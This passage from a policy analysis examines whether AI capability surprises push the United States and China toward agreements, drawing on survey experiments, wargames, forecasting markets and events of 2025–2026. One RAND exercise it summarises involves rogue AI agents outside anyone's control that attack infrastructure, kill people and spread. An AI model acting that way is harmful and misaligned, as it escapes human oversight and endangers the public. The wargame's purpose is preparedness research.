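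The autumn of 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, may already be such a case. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* describes how confirmation emerged bit by bit over several years, in a remark by the CIA director, a book and academic studies, and attracted little attention. A danger that the public learns about so gradually is unlikely to open a policy window.

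The success rate also depends on how events are grouped. The count so far treats years of American and Soviet naval encounters as one success and the Hainan collision alone as one failure. If the American and Chinese encounters from 2001 to 2014 were grouped into one case, it would end with the 2014 memoranda and count as a success under a long enough deadline. If every bump and close pass in the 1960s were a separate case, the success rate would be tiny. Counting by series and counting by incident are both valid, but a forecaster who uses a rate per series must also estimate the probability that a series occurs.

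Research on AI governance tends to repeat the bias. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the precedents that scholars use and finds many successful institutions and signed treaties, such as the IAEA and the agreements on missiles and chemical weapons. Studying how these work is sensible when designing a new treaty, but it cannot show how often a shock leads to one, because the shocks that produced no treaty are missing. The comparison behind the five conditions deliberately included failures, but its cases were also selected because AI researchers often mention them and because their outcomes varied, so its proportion of successes is not a reliable estimate of the true rate.

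The Cuban crisis is also a biased example, because historians can study the agreements that followed only because it ended peacefully. Finke cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, at least a third of similar crises would have ended with no hotline and perhaps no governments able to negotiate one.

Selection bias also makes crises look more necessary than they are, because a list that starts with shocks leaves out agreements that states reached without one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and in 1972 to limit missile defences. Neither agreement followed a disaster of the kind it was meant to prevent, and the 1972 treaty was more restrictive than anything the nine events produced.

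A response rate drawn only from famous crises is reasonable for AI shocks on the scale of Chernobyl or the Cuban missile crisis, because those would be famous too. The trigger probability must then cover only events on that scale. Counting every AI-assisted cyberattack as a trigger and then applying that rate would greatly overstate the chance of an agreement.

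## Experiments, crisis exercises and forecasts

Nobody can test whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have set up their hotline without the Cuban Missile Crisis. Experiments can address similar questions on a small scale by showing an imaginary crisis to some people and not to others. In crisis exercises, players decide what a government should do. Forecasters estimate the chance of an incident or an agreement directly.

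### The 42-person experiment

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* (2025) describes a pilot study of a capability surprise. Its author recruited 42 people from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum whose members have a strong interest in the dangers of advanced AI. They estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years.

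About half of them, chosen at random, first read a scenario in which they were the US president. China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China intends to give it control of the country's systems, including the military, within days or weeks. China seems to be hiding its position to delay a response, and no better intelligence will arrive in time. The president's security team unanimously recommends an immediate military strike. Participants had to say whether they would authorise it, and then gave their estimates.

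| Event in the next 100 years | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that read the scenario. The author reports a combined p-value of 0.040, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the scenario had no effect. In the same group, 38% authorised the strike.

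The experiment therefore offers some evidence that imagining a vivid surprise raises people's forecasts of cooperation, but it does not measure how likely cooperation would be after a real one. Participants were forecasting the actual next century, so a higher estimate could mean that they now thought a crisis was more likely (the trigger probability), that they expected a crisis to lead to cooperation (the response probability), or both. The experiment cannot separate these two probabilities.

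It also cannot show how governments would act. Of the people whose forecasts of cooperation had apparently risen, 38% also chose to attack. But they could only accept or reject a strike and had no option to call Beijing, so this figure is not a good estimate of how often a president would choose war. If 21 people read the scenario, 38% is eight of them, and the true share among similar people could easily be from 21% to 59%.

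The estimates cover 100 years, so they are hard to apply to the next decade. If the chance of a robust pause were the same every year, 13% over a century would be 1.4% over ten years, and 19% would be 2.1%. For the weapons agreement, the ten-year figures would be 4.8% and 6.3%. But many LessWrong readers expect AI to transform the world within decades, so they may have put most of their probability in the early years, though their answers don't show how much.

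The p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. The author describes the method only as "a simple combined test", and the result depends heavily on how that test treated the four questions. Suppose the answers to each question had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 21 people in each group, the standard error of each difference would be about 8 points, so none of the four differences would be strong evidence on its own. The average difference is 6.75 points. If the four questions were independent, a one-sided test would give a p-value of 0.04, as reported. But someone who is hopeful about inspections is probably also hopeful about a joint project. With a correlation of 0.5 between the answers, the p-value would be 0.13.

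### Other survey experiments

A similar scenario had no clear effect on people's attitudes. LessWrong user mikko ran two experiments on people in the United States, with 39 and 40 participants. In the first, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. In the second, they had to decide as president whether to strike China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed support for international cooperation.

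Support was already too high to rise much. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that no country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged above 6, and preference for a joint project over a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. As a commenter pointed out, people would probably object to one country having sole control of almost anything. The samples were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 20 people in each group, an experiment would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

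The two results are compatible because someone can strongly favour a joint project and still think it will never happen. A crisis could change that forecast without changing the person's attitude to the project.

The strike decision divided people much more sharply. In mikko's second experiment, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the attack, although the two groups had similar attitudes to cooperation. The percentages probably rest on about ten people each, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss. It suggests that the response to the same surprise may depend heavily on who is president, as Bidgood found for nuclear crises, and that general support for cooperation is a poor predictor of what people would choose under threat.

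An older experiment, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tested arguments instead of events. Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China, most of which had little effect. One message made readers 27% less likely to agree that the United States should invest more in military AI, and more likely to see that investment as incompatible with cooperation. Public opinion on military AI can therefore change when people hear about the harm a race might cause. But reading an argument in 2018 or 2019 is very different from learning that an AI system has cut off the electricity.

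None of these experiments had participants read a realistic report of an AI accident and then say whether they supported a specific international limit. A useful experiment would describe the same damage to everyone but tell some participants that an AI had malfunctioned and others that China had used it to attack. If support for a limit rose only in the first group, that would be direct evidence that support depends on who or what people blame for the damage.

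### Races and late agreements in Intelligence Rising

Crisis exercises with human players come closer to the decisions that governments would face. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing the others' choices. It can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides the results using dice and a good deal of judgement.

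*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that players agreed to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI in only a "few games", but gives no exact number. If "few" meant six, the rate would be 14%, including agreements that players later broke.

After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply. The facilitator made cheating harder if the teams had put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway.

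The final stage of the games, when one side is close to building AI that would transform society, is the most relevant to capability surprises. The two governments often started negotiating at this point, but under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. Agreements they signed in a hurry often collapsed into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

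According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best chance of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then signing agreements with rigorous verification. A late shock leaves no time for these steps. The games therefore support preparing an agreement before a crisis and give little reason to expect that a sudden breakthrough would lead to a reliable agreement.

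However, the facilitators strongly influenced what happened. They designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. The same three people ran the games, judged the players' moves and helped write the paper. Written reports existed for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory for the rest. Those reports rated how prominent agreements were in each game, so the team could have published at least a partial count.

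The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so, and many groups came from circles already worried about AI risk. Of the 35 games held in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The facilitators found that the Chinese team generally acted more consistently than the American team to reduce extreme risks. That may reflect how the players, who were mostly Western, imagine China more than how Beijing would behave.

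Players in crisis exercises can escalate without a capability surprise. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator warned that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

### Attribution and rivalry in RAND's exercises

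RAND's *Day After* exercises focus more on how officials interpret an event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. They face a cyberattack that has taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused similar trouble around the world. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading.

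RAND ran this scenario four times, with 50 participants in total, including current and former officials. The players wanted different responses depending on the culprit. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to stop Beijing from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

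They considered these responses mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help. Once players knew that a rogue AI was responsible, those in all four runs thought cooperation with China was vital. Smith and colleagues list a back channel to Beijing among the capabilities the players wanted. This is the clearest evidence from any of the exercises that an AI accident can lead American officials to seek cooperation with a rival.

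The result falls far short of supporting a 100% response probability. Only the American side played, so the exercise did not test whether China would answer or what it would ask for in return. The scenario also gave the players a definitive attribution after one week, which real investigators might not manage. Even with a rogue AI to deal with, the players still worried about China and wanted ways to deter it from exploiting the chaos. They asked for a communication agreement, which is near the bottom of the ladder.

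*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario closer to a capability surprise. American players learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. A leading American company then announced that it had already built AGI and asked the government for support.

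Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American AI, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues do not report how many players were in each group. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and those who thought the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

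This is what the trust dilemma predicts for an event that is both frightening and attractive. The same news made winning look more valuable to some players and racing look more dangerous to others. A change of adviser could therefore alter the response even if the facts stayed the same.

In three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each country to respond as cabinet members to criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Then a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and freely available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so restricting the first model was no longer enough. The officials concluded that they needed international cooperation but that negotiations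 were too slow to help during the crisis, and they wanted frameworks that could start working quickly. They also debated whether to share threat intelligence with possible adversaries. No team played a rival state, so the exercises could not test whether one would have accepted an offer to cooperate.

Officials have even less time in a military incident. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes taking part in a wargame in Washington in which an AI-enabled defensive system set off a crisis between the United States and China. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that not knowing what a rival's algorithms can do makes escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are fighting below the nuclear threshold. If that is right, information-sharing would help most after fighting starts, when governments are least likely to agree to it.

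### Why a count of games is not a probability

Organisers of crisis exercises usually warn against turning the results into success rates. In a set of wargames about Taiwan that The Republic of Agora (2024) republished, Chinese teams faced defeat in 12 games and recommended using nuclear weapons in seven of them (58%), but the report cautions that the probability of nuclear use cannot be inferred from the results.

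Designers choose scenarios to be interesting. RAND picked a rogue AI because it wanted to study loss of control, so four runs out of four can't be used to estimate how often an ambiguous cyberattack turns out to be an accident. War on the Rocks adds that wargames typically have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that players have a strong bias toward action. People in a two-hour game have come to make decisions, while a real government can wait and often does.

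The goal of RAND's exercises is preparedness, not prediction, according to Girven, who wrote about the programme after 52 runs of nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total number of runs is now in the hundreds. With that many, RAND could conduct an experiment by randomly assigning groups to different versions of a scenario and recording whether each group recommended an agreement. Adding a Chinese team with real negotiating power would make the results more informative.

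### Forecasts of an agreement

Forecasting platforms do produce probabilities with dates. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A related question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks whether both countries will have signed one. The forecasts below all predate the events of 2026:

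| Forecast | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty, December 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty, mid-2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Treaty signed, January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |

The estimates depend heavily on whether the question is about signing a treaty or being party to one. At every date, the chance of being party to a treaty is only slightly more than half the chance of signing one. That gap is reasonable, since governments can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States and China, for example, signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996 and have not ratified it. But only 19 people had forecast on the signing question, so part of the difference may be noise.

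These forecasts are for the stronger kinds of agreement. A treaty to monitor AI development would involve something like mutual inspection, and a treaty to control it would include limits. A hotline agreement would involve neither, so the chance of some agreement must be higher than the probabilities in the table.

The January 2025 forecast gives a 35% chance of a signed treaty before 2030, a period of five years. The mid-2025 forecast gives a 19% chance of being party to one over about four and a half years, which is equivalent to 21% over five years if the yearly chance is constant. The mid-2025 forecast also implies that, if there is still no treaty in 2030, the chance over the following five years is only about 14%. Its forecasters evidently did not expect growing alarm about AI to make a treaty steadily more likely.

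Participants in the LessWrong pilot were far more pessimistic than Metaculus users. Those who had not read the scenario put the chance of mutual inspections within a century at 23%, while Metaculus users put the chance of a treaty by 2040 at 40%. Some participants may have expected AI to end international politics as we know it before any inspections could begin. Either way, the choice of forecasters makes a much bigger difference than the scenario, which added 5 to 9 points.

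Forecasts of domestic action help show what kind of treaty people expect. Metaculus users put the chance of the United States restricting computing capacity before 2050 at about 40%. If a treaty is 71% likely by 2040 but domestic restrictions are only 40% likely by 2050, many of the expected treaties must be ones that monitor AI without capping computing power. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast gives a 50% chance that a major government will restrict an AI release by 2030. This is well above the treaty forecasts for that date, which makes sense because a government can act at home without other governments' consent.

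### Forecasts of incidents

The closest forecast for AI-related conflict between states is much higher than Longterm Wiki's 5–10%. In 2025, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a play-money prediction market, gave a 59% chance that a state would attack or threaten another before 2030. The attack or threat must be "explicitly due to the target nation state's real or supposed AI capability advances". The market uses the United Nations' definition of aggression, which concerns armed force.

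The definition probably explains much of the gap. A threat is enough for the market to resolve as "yes", and AI only has to be the reason for the dispute, so an ordinary missile strike could also count. If an autonomous drone sank a foreign ship by mistake, that would not count, although it would clearly be an AI-related international incident. A covert attack on a data centre might not count either, because the attacker would probably not explain its motive in public.

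Trading in the market was also very light, so a few enthusiastic traders could have moved the price. But even if the true probability is only half of 59%, and half of those cases involve only threats, about 15% would be left for actual aggression over AI. That is above the top of the wiki's range, even without counting accidents or AI-assisted attacks.

The MIT survey, which puts 18 risks above 10%, remains the better guide to serious incidents that need not involve two states. Neither source suggests that triggering events are rare, but neither shows whether governments would respond with an agreement.

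### The response probability

None of these forecasts estimates the response probability. The closest figure is the 40% from the researcher who introduced the concept of risk awareness moments. It is the probability of serious negotiations, rather than a signed agreement, if both countries are deeply alarmed for any reason.

In one conditional question on Metaculus, 11 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a US–China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The condition came true and no treaty followed, so the first forecast counted and Metaculus annulled the second. The same format, with a defined AI incident in place of the TikTok ban or sale, would produce estimates of the chance of an agreement after a shock and the chance without one.

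Even those numbers would not fully isolate the effect of the shock. The TikTok forecasters may have thought a ban would damage relations, or just that it would be a sign that relations were already bad. Likewise, an AI incident could be a sign of fast progress, which might change the chance of a treaty even without the incident.

Until someone asks the question, the existing forecasts can at least limit the answer. Let t be the chance of a trigger before 2030, r the chance of a treaty by then if the trigger happens, and b the chance of a treaty if it does not. The overall chance of a treaty is:

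t × r + (1 − t) × b

Setting this equal to the 19% from mid-2025 gives the response probability that each trigger estimate would require:

| Chance of a trigger (t) | r if b is 0 | r if b is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 59%, Manifold's figure for aggression or threats over AI | 32% | 25% |
| 37%, at least one of Longterm Wiki's three triggers | 51% | 34% |
| 15%, Longterm Wiki's midpoint for a capability surprise | Impossible | 70% |

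The first column of results assumes that states will sign a treaty only after the trigger in that row. This cannot hold in the last row, because an event with a 15% chance cannot account for a 19% chance of a treaty, even if it always leads to one. Anyone who accepts both numbers must expect that a treaty could also come about without that event. If threats over AI are as likely as Manifold's traders thought, either at least two-thirds of the cases in which they occur must end without a treaty by 2030, or the 19% is too low.

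## AI capability surprises since 2025 and how states responded

The historical cases include only three capability surprises, all from the early nuclear age. AI has produced four candidates in less than two years: DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Mythos, the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and the discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Forecasters also gave probabilities for many AI advances beforehand, so we can check who was surprised and by how much.

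### The forecasters' record

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. They had given these probabilities to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
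| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If a surprise is a result that a panel gave less than a 10% chance, three of the four results surprised the superforecasters and one surprised the specialists. Four questions are a small sample, and unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four results. The same people overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about new technology.

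An earlier experiment had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters had considered the actual scores very unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate the scores.

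People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts from 421 of them, mostly junior AI professionals who already expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming benchmark.

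The forecasters' largest benchmark error was in cybersecurity, where they expected models to reach 62% and models reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Abilities in these two areas are the most likely to alarm a government. But the forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

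*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) recruited 339 prominent computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy specialists because policymakers would be inclined to consult them. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was on the panel, also found that most forecasters expected models to handle three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, which models did in April.

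Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

By November 2026, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of their scenario, and had called this "very unexpected". They relied on a rough estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

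### What the record does to a 10–20% estimate

A capability surprise could come from any of many abilities, so its probability can be high even if each particular advance is unlikely. Suppose that there are ten dangerous abilities, that each has a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one arrives is then:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

That is within the published range of 10–20%. But if forecasters have underestimated AI and the true chance for each ability is 8%, the result is 57%. The abilities are not independent, since one better model could bring several at once, and this lowers the result. Even so, given forecasters' record, 10–20% looks much too low for the chance that some important advance surprises experts by 2030.

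The range is easier to defend if the advance must also alarm governments. Whether that happens depends on what the new ability is, who has it and what officials think they can do with it.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model worked through problems step by step before answering, performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several maths and programming tests, and was free to download. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

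R1 surprised investors and politicians, but close observers had less reason to be surprised. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024. In December it published the model it built R1 on, along with the $5.6 million training cost that later caused much of the alarm. That figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research or chip purchases.

The United States responded mainly by trying to stay ahead. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign a declaration that China signed. Senators from both parties urged tighter controls on chips. In April the administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it eased this policy in July.

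Other governments restricted access to DeepSeek. Italy's data-protection regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia and Taiwan banned its products from government devices. They cited privacy and security concerns that would have applied to a much weaker Chinese model too. China treated DeepSeek as a success rather than a danger, and Xi Jinping invited its founder to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

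R1 was only partly responsible for the race that followed. Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American AI infrastructure, one day after R1's release and before the panic over the model. The Biden administration had been tightening chip controls since 2022. Still, as after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, Washington responded to a narrower lead by seeking a new one, and neither Washington nor Beijing proposed a pause.

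### Mythos and the export controls of June 2026

Mythos alarmed officials in the United States, where it was built. It was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, and cybersecurity was the field in which the 421 forecasters had made their worst benchmark error. Anthropic first responded, in April 2026, by withholding the model from the public. The US government's strongest response came two months later, after Anthropic had introduced two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

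On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic disabled both models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore first learned its contents from Anthropic.

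The Commerce Department soon eased the controls, with a letter in late June that let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the arrangement as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

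The American action was both precautionary and competitive. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) links Washington's closer oversight to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. An export control keeps a dangerous capability from a rival but doesn't require the country that has it to stop development. Beijing could see such a control as an attempt to preserve a lead.

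Chatham House argues that the repeated policy changes undercut safety and governance worldwide. They would also make an American promise harder to trust, because a Chinese negotiator who had watched Washington impose and lift a major restriction in less than three weeks would want to know what would keep a three-year training limit in place.

On June 22, US and allied intelligence agencies issued a joint warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement that the timeline "is not years, it is months". Allies can issue such a warning without inspecting each other or giving up an advantage, so it is weak evidence about whether rivals could agree.

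Mythos is nevertheless the best recent case of a capability surprise that brought rivals closer. MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point in efforts to restart talks between Washington and Beijing, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel later in 2026. Other events and a planned series of summits also pushed them toward agreement, so the order of events alone does not establish how much Mythos contributed.

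### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents.

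Few forecasters had expected such a result so soon:

| Group and date of forecast | Forecast for AI and a major open problem |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 |
| Experts on the panel of Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | 20% by 2030; 60% by 2040 |
| Todd, 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| 17 Metaculus forecasters, mid-2026 | Median date of December 2035 |

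Some of these forecasts were low because of the rules for counting a problem as solved. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance mainly because of the two-year rule. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, twice the panel's median. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Under either set of rules, the question remains open even though the advance has happened, so a forecast meant to give governments early warning needs a test that can be met sooner.

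Mathematicians close to the problem were surprised less by which problem AI solved than by how fast it had progressed. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Martin Hairer, a leading mathematician, saying that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium Problem to fall. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Specialists had begun to revise their views before September. In August, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet against AI's ability to write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

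In October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers on hundreds of problems. Some contained advances related to three of the remaining Millennium Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Relative to earlier forecasts, this was probably the largest of the four capability surprises.

Governments also visibly responded less to it than to the other surprises. Most of the argument was among mathematicians and AI companies, over credit, the companies' conduct and whether people could learn anything from the proofs. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement of protest. OpenAI set up an independent advisory group, which has no say in how fast the company pursues new results. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who works on safety at OpenAI, complained that the news was meant to inform people of AI's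 capabilities but had not done so.

The results met some of the eight conditions for a warning shot, because they were sudden, unexpected and clearly due to AI. But a proof about fluids doesn't frighten most people, and the backlash was against how companies treated mathematicians. It produced no proposal that two governments could negotiate over.

The results also came out of competition between two American companies. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports OpenAI's account that it spent millions of dollars in computing power running its model on the Millennium Problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have had to change incentives within the United States as well as between the two countries.

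### The cryptography statement

AI's mathematical ability became a matter for governments once it affected cryptography. Modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in practice, so a system that is very good at mathematics may find flaws in it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, though neither attack affected systems in use.

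The warnings in December went further. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects American government networks, said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agency described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. In a second statement, the NSA and two other American government bodies said there was not yet an immediate and widespread threat.

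On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. American and British officials had been aiming for the start of 2031.

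Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It too saw no immediate threat. The public accounts of two governments and two rival companies agree, which is good evidence that the surprise was real, even though outsiders can't examine the findings. They don't show who else was surprised, because intelligence agencies keep their own discoveries secret. Chinese codebreakers may already have known of the weaknesses, or may have learned from the announcement that there was something to look for.

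The first government response was mainly defensive, but it included an attempt to restrict research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it. They argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that American labs were not the only ones doing this work.

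The argument for continuing the research because a rival may be close to the same discovery supports both faster defence and a faster race. It is strong if the rival is close, because a side that paused would not learn about weaknesses in its own systems. If the rival is far behind, continuing the research creates knowledge that someone might steal. The companies have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their strongest models, which reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it.

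This surprise is unusually well suited to cooperation in one respect, because Chinese banks and ministries need secure communications as much as American ones do. But an unrepaired weakness is valuable to any intelligence agency that knows about it. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and American agencies have the same incentive to collect Chinese messages. Each government would like to repair its own systems first, so sharing a warning would help protect both countries but give up the sharer's advantage.

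The companies mention only the US government in their statement. By December 5, three days after the first public warning, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced that it had approached the other about the findings. It is too early to count this case as a failure, since the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline.

### Precaution at home and between states

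Governments and companies took several precautions in 2026 that were not progress toward an international agreement. For example, the June US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Together with the controls on Anthropic, however, the order gave Washington considerable power over releases. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Lawfare has called the result a licensing system in practice.

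Early access could make the next surprise less chaotic by giving officials some time to prepare, but it gives China no notice. If American officials used the 30 days to find military applications for a model, Beijing would have more reason to worry about each release. The same procedure could support an agreement if the two governments exchanged warnings about dangers they had found, but the order does not depend on such an exchange.

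Companies have restrained themselves too. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so they wanted to reassure governments and attract investors.

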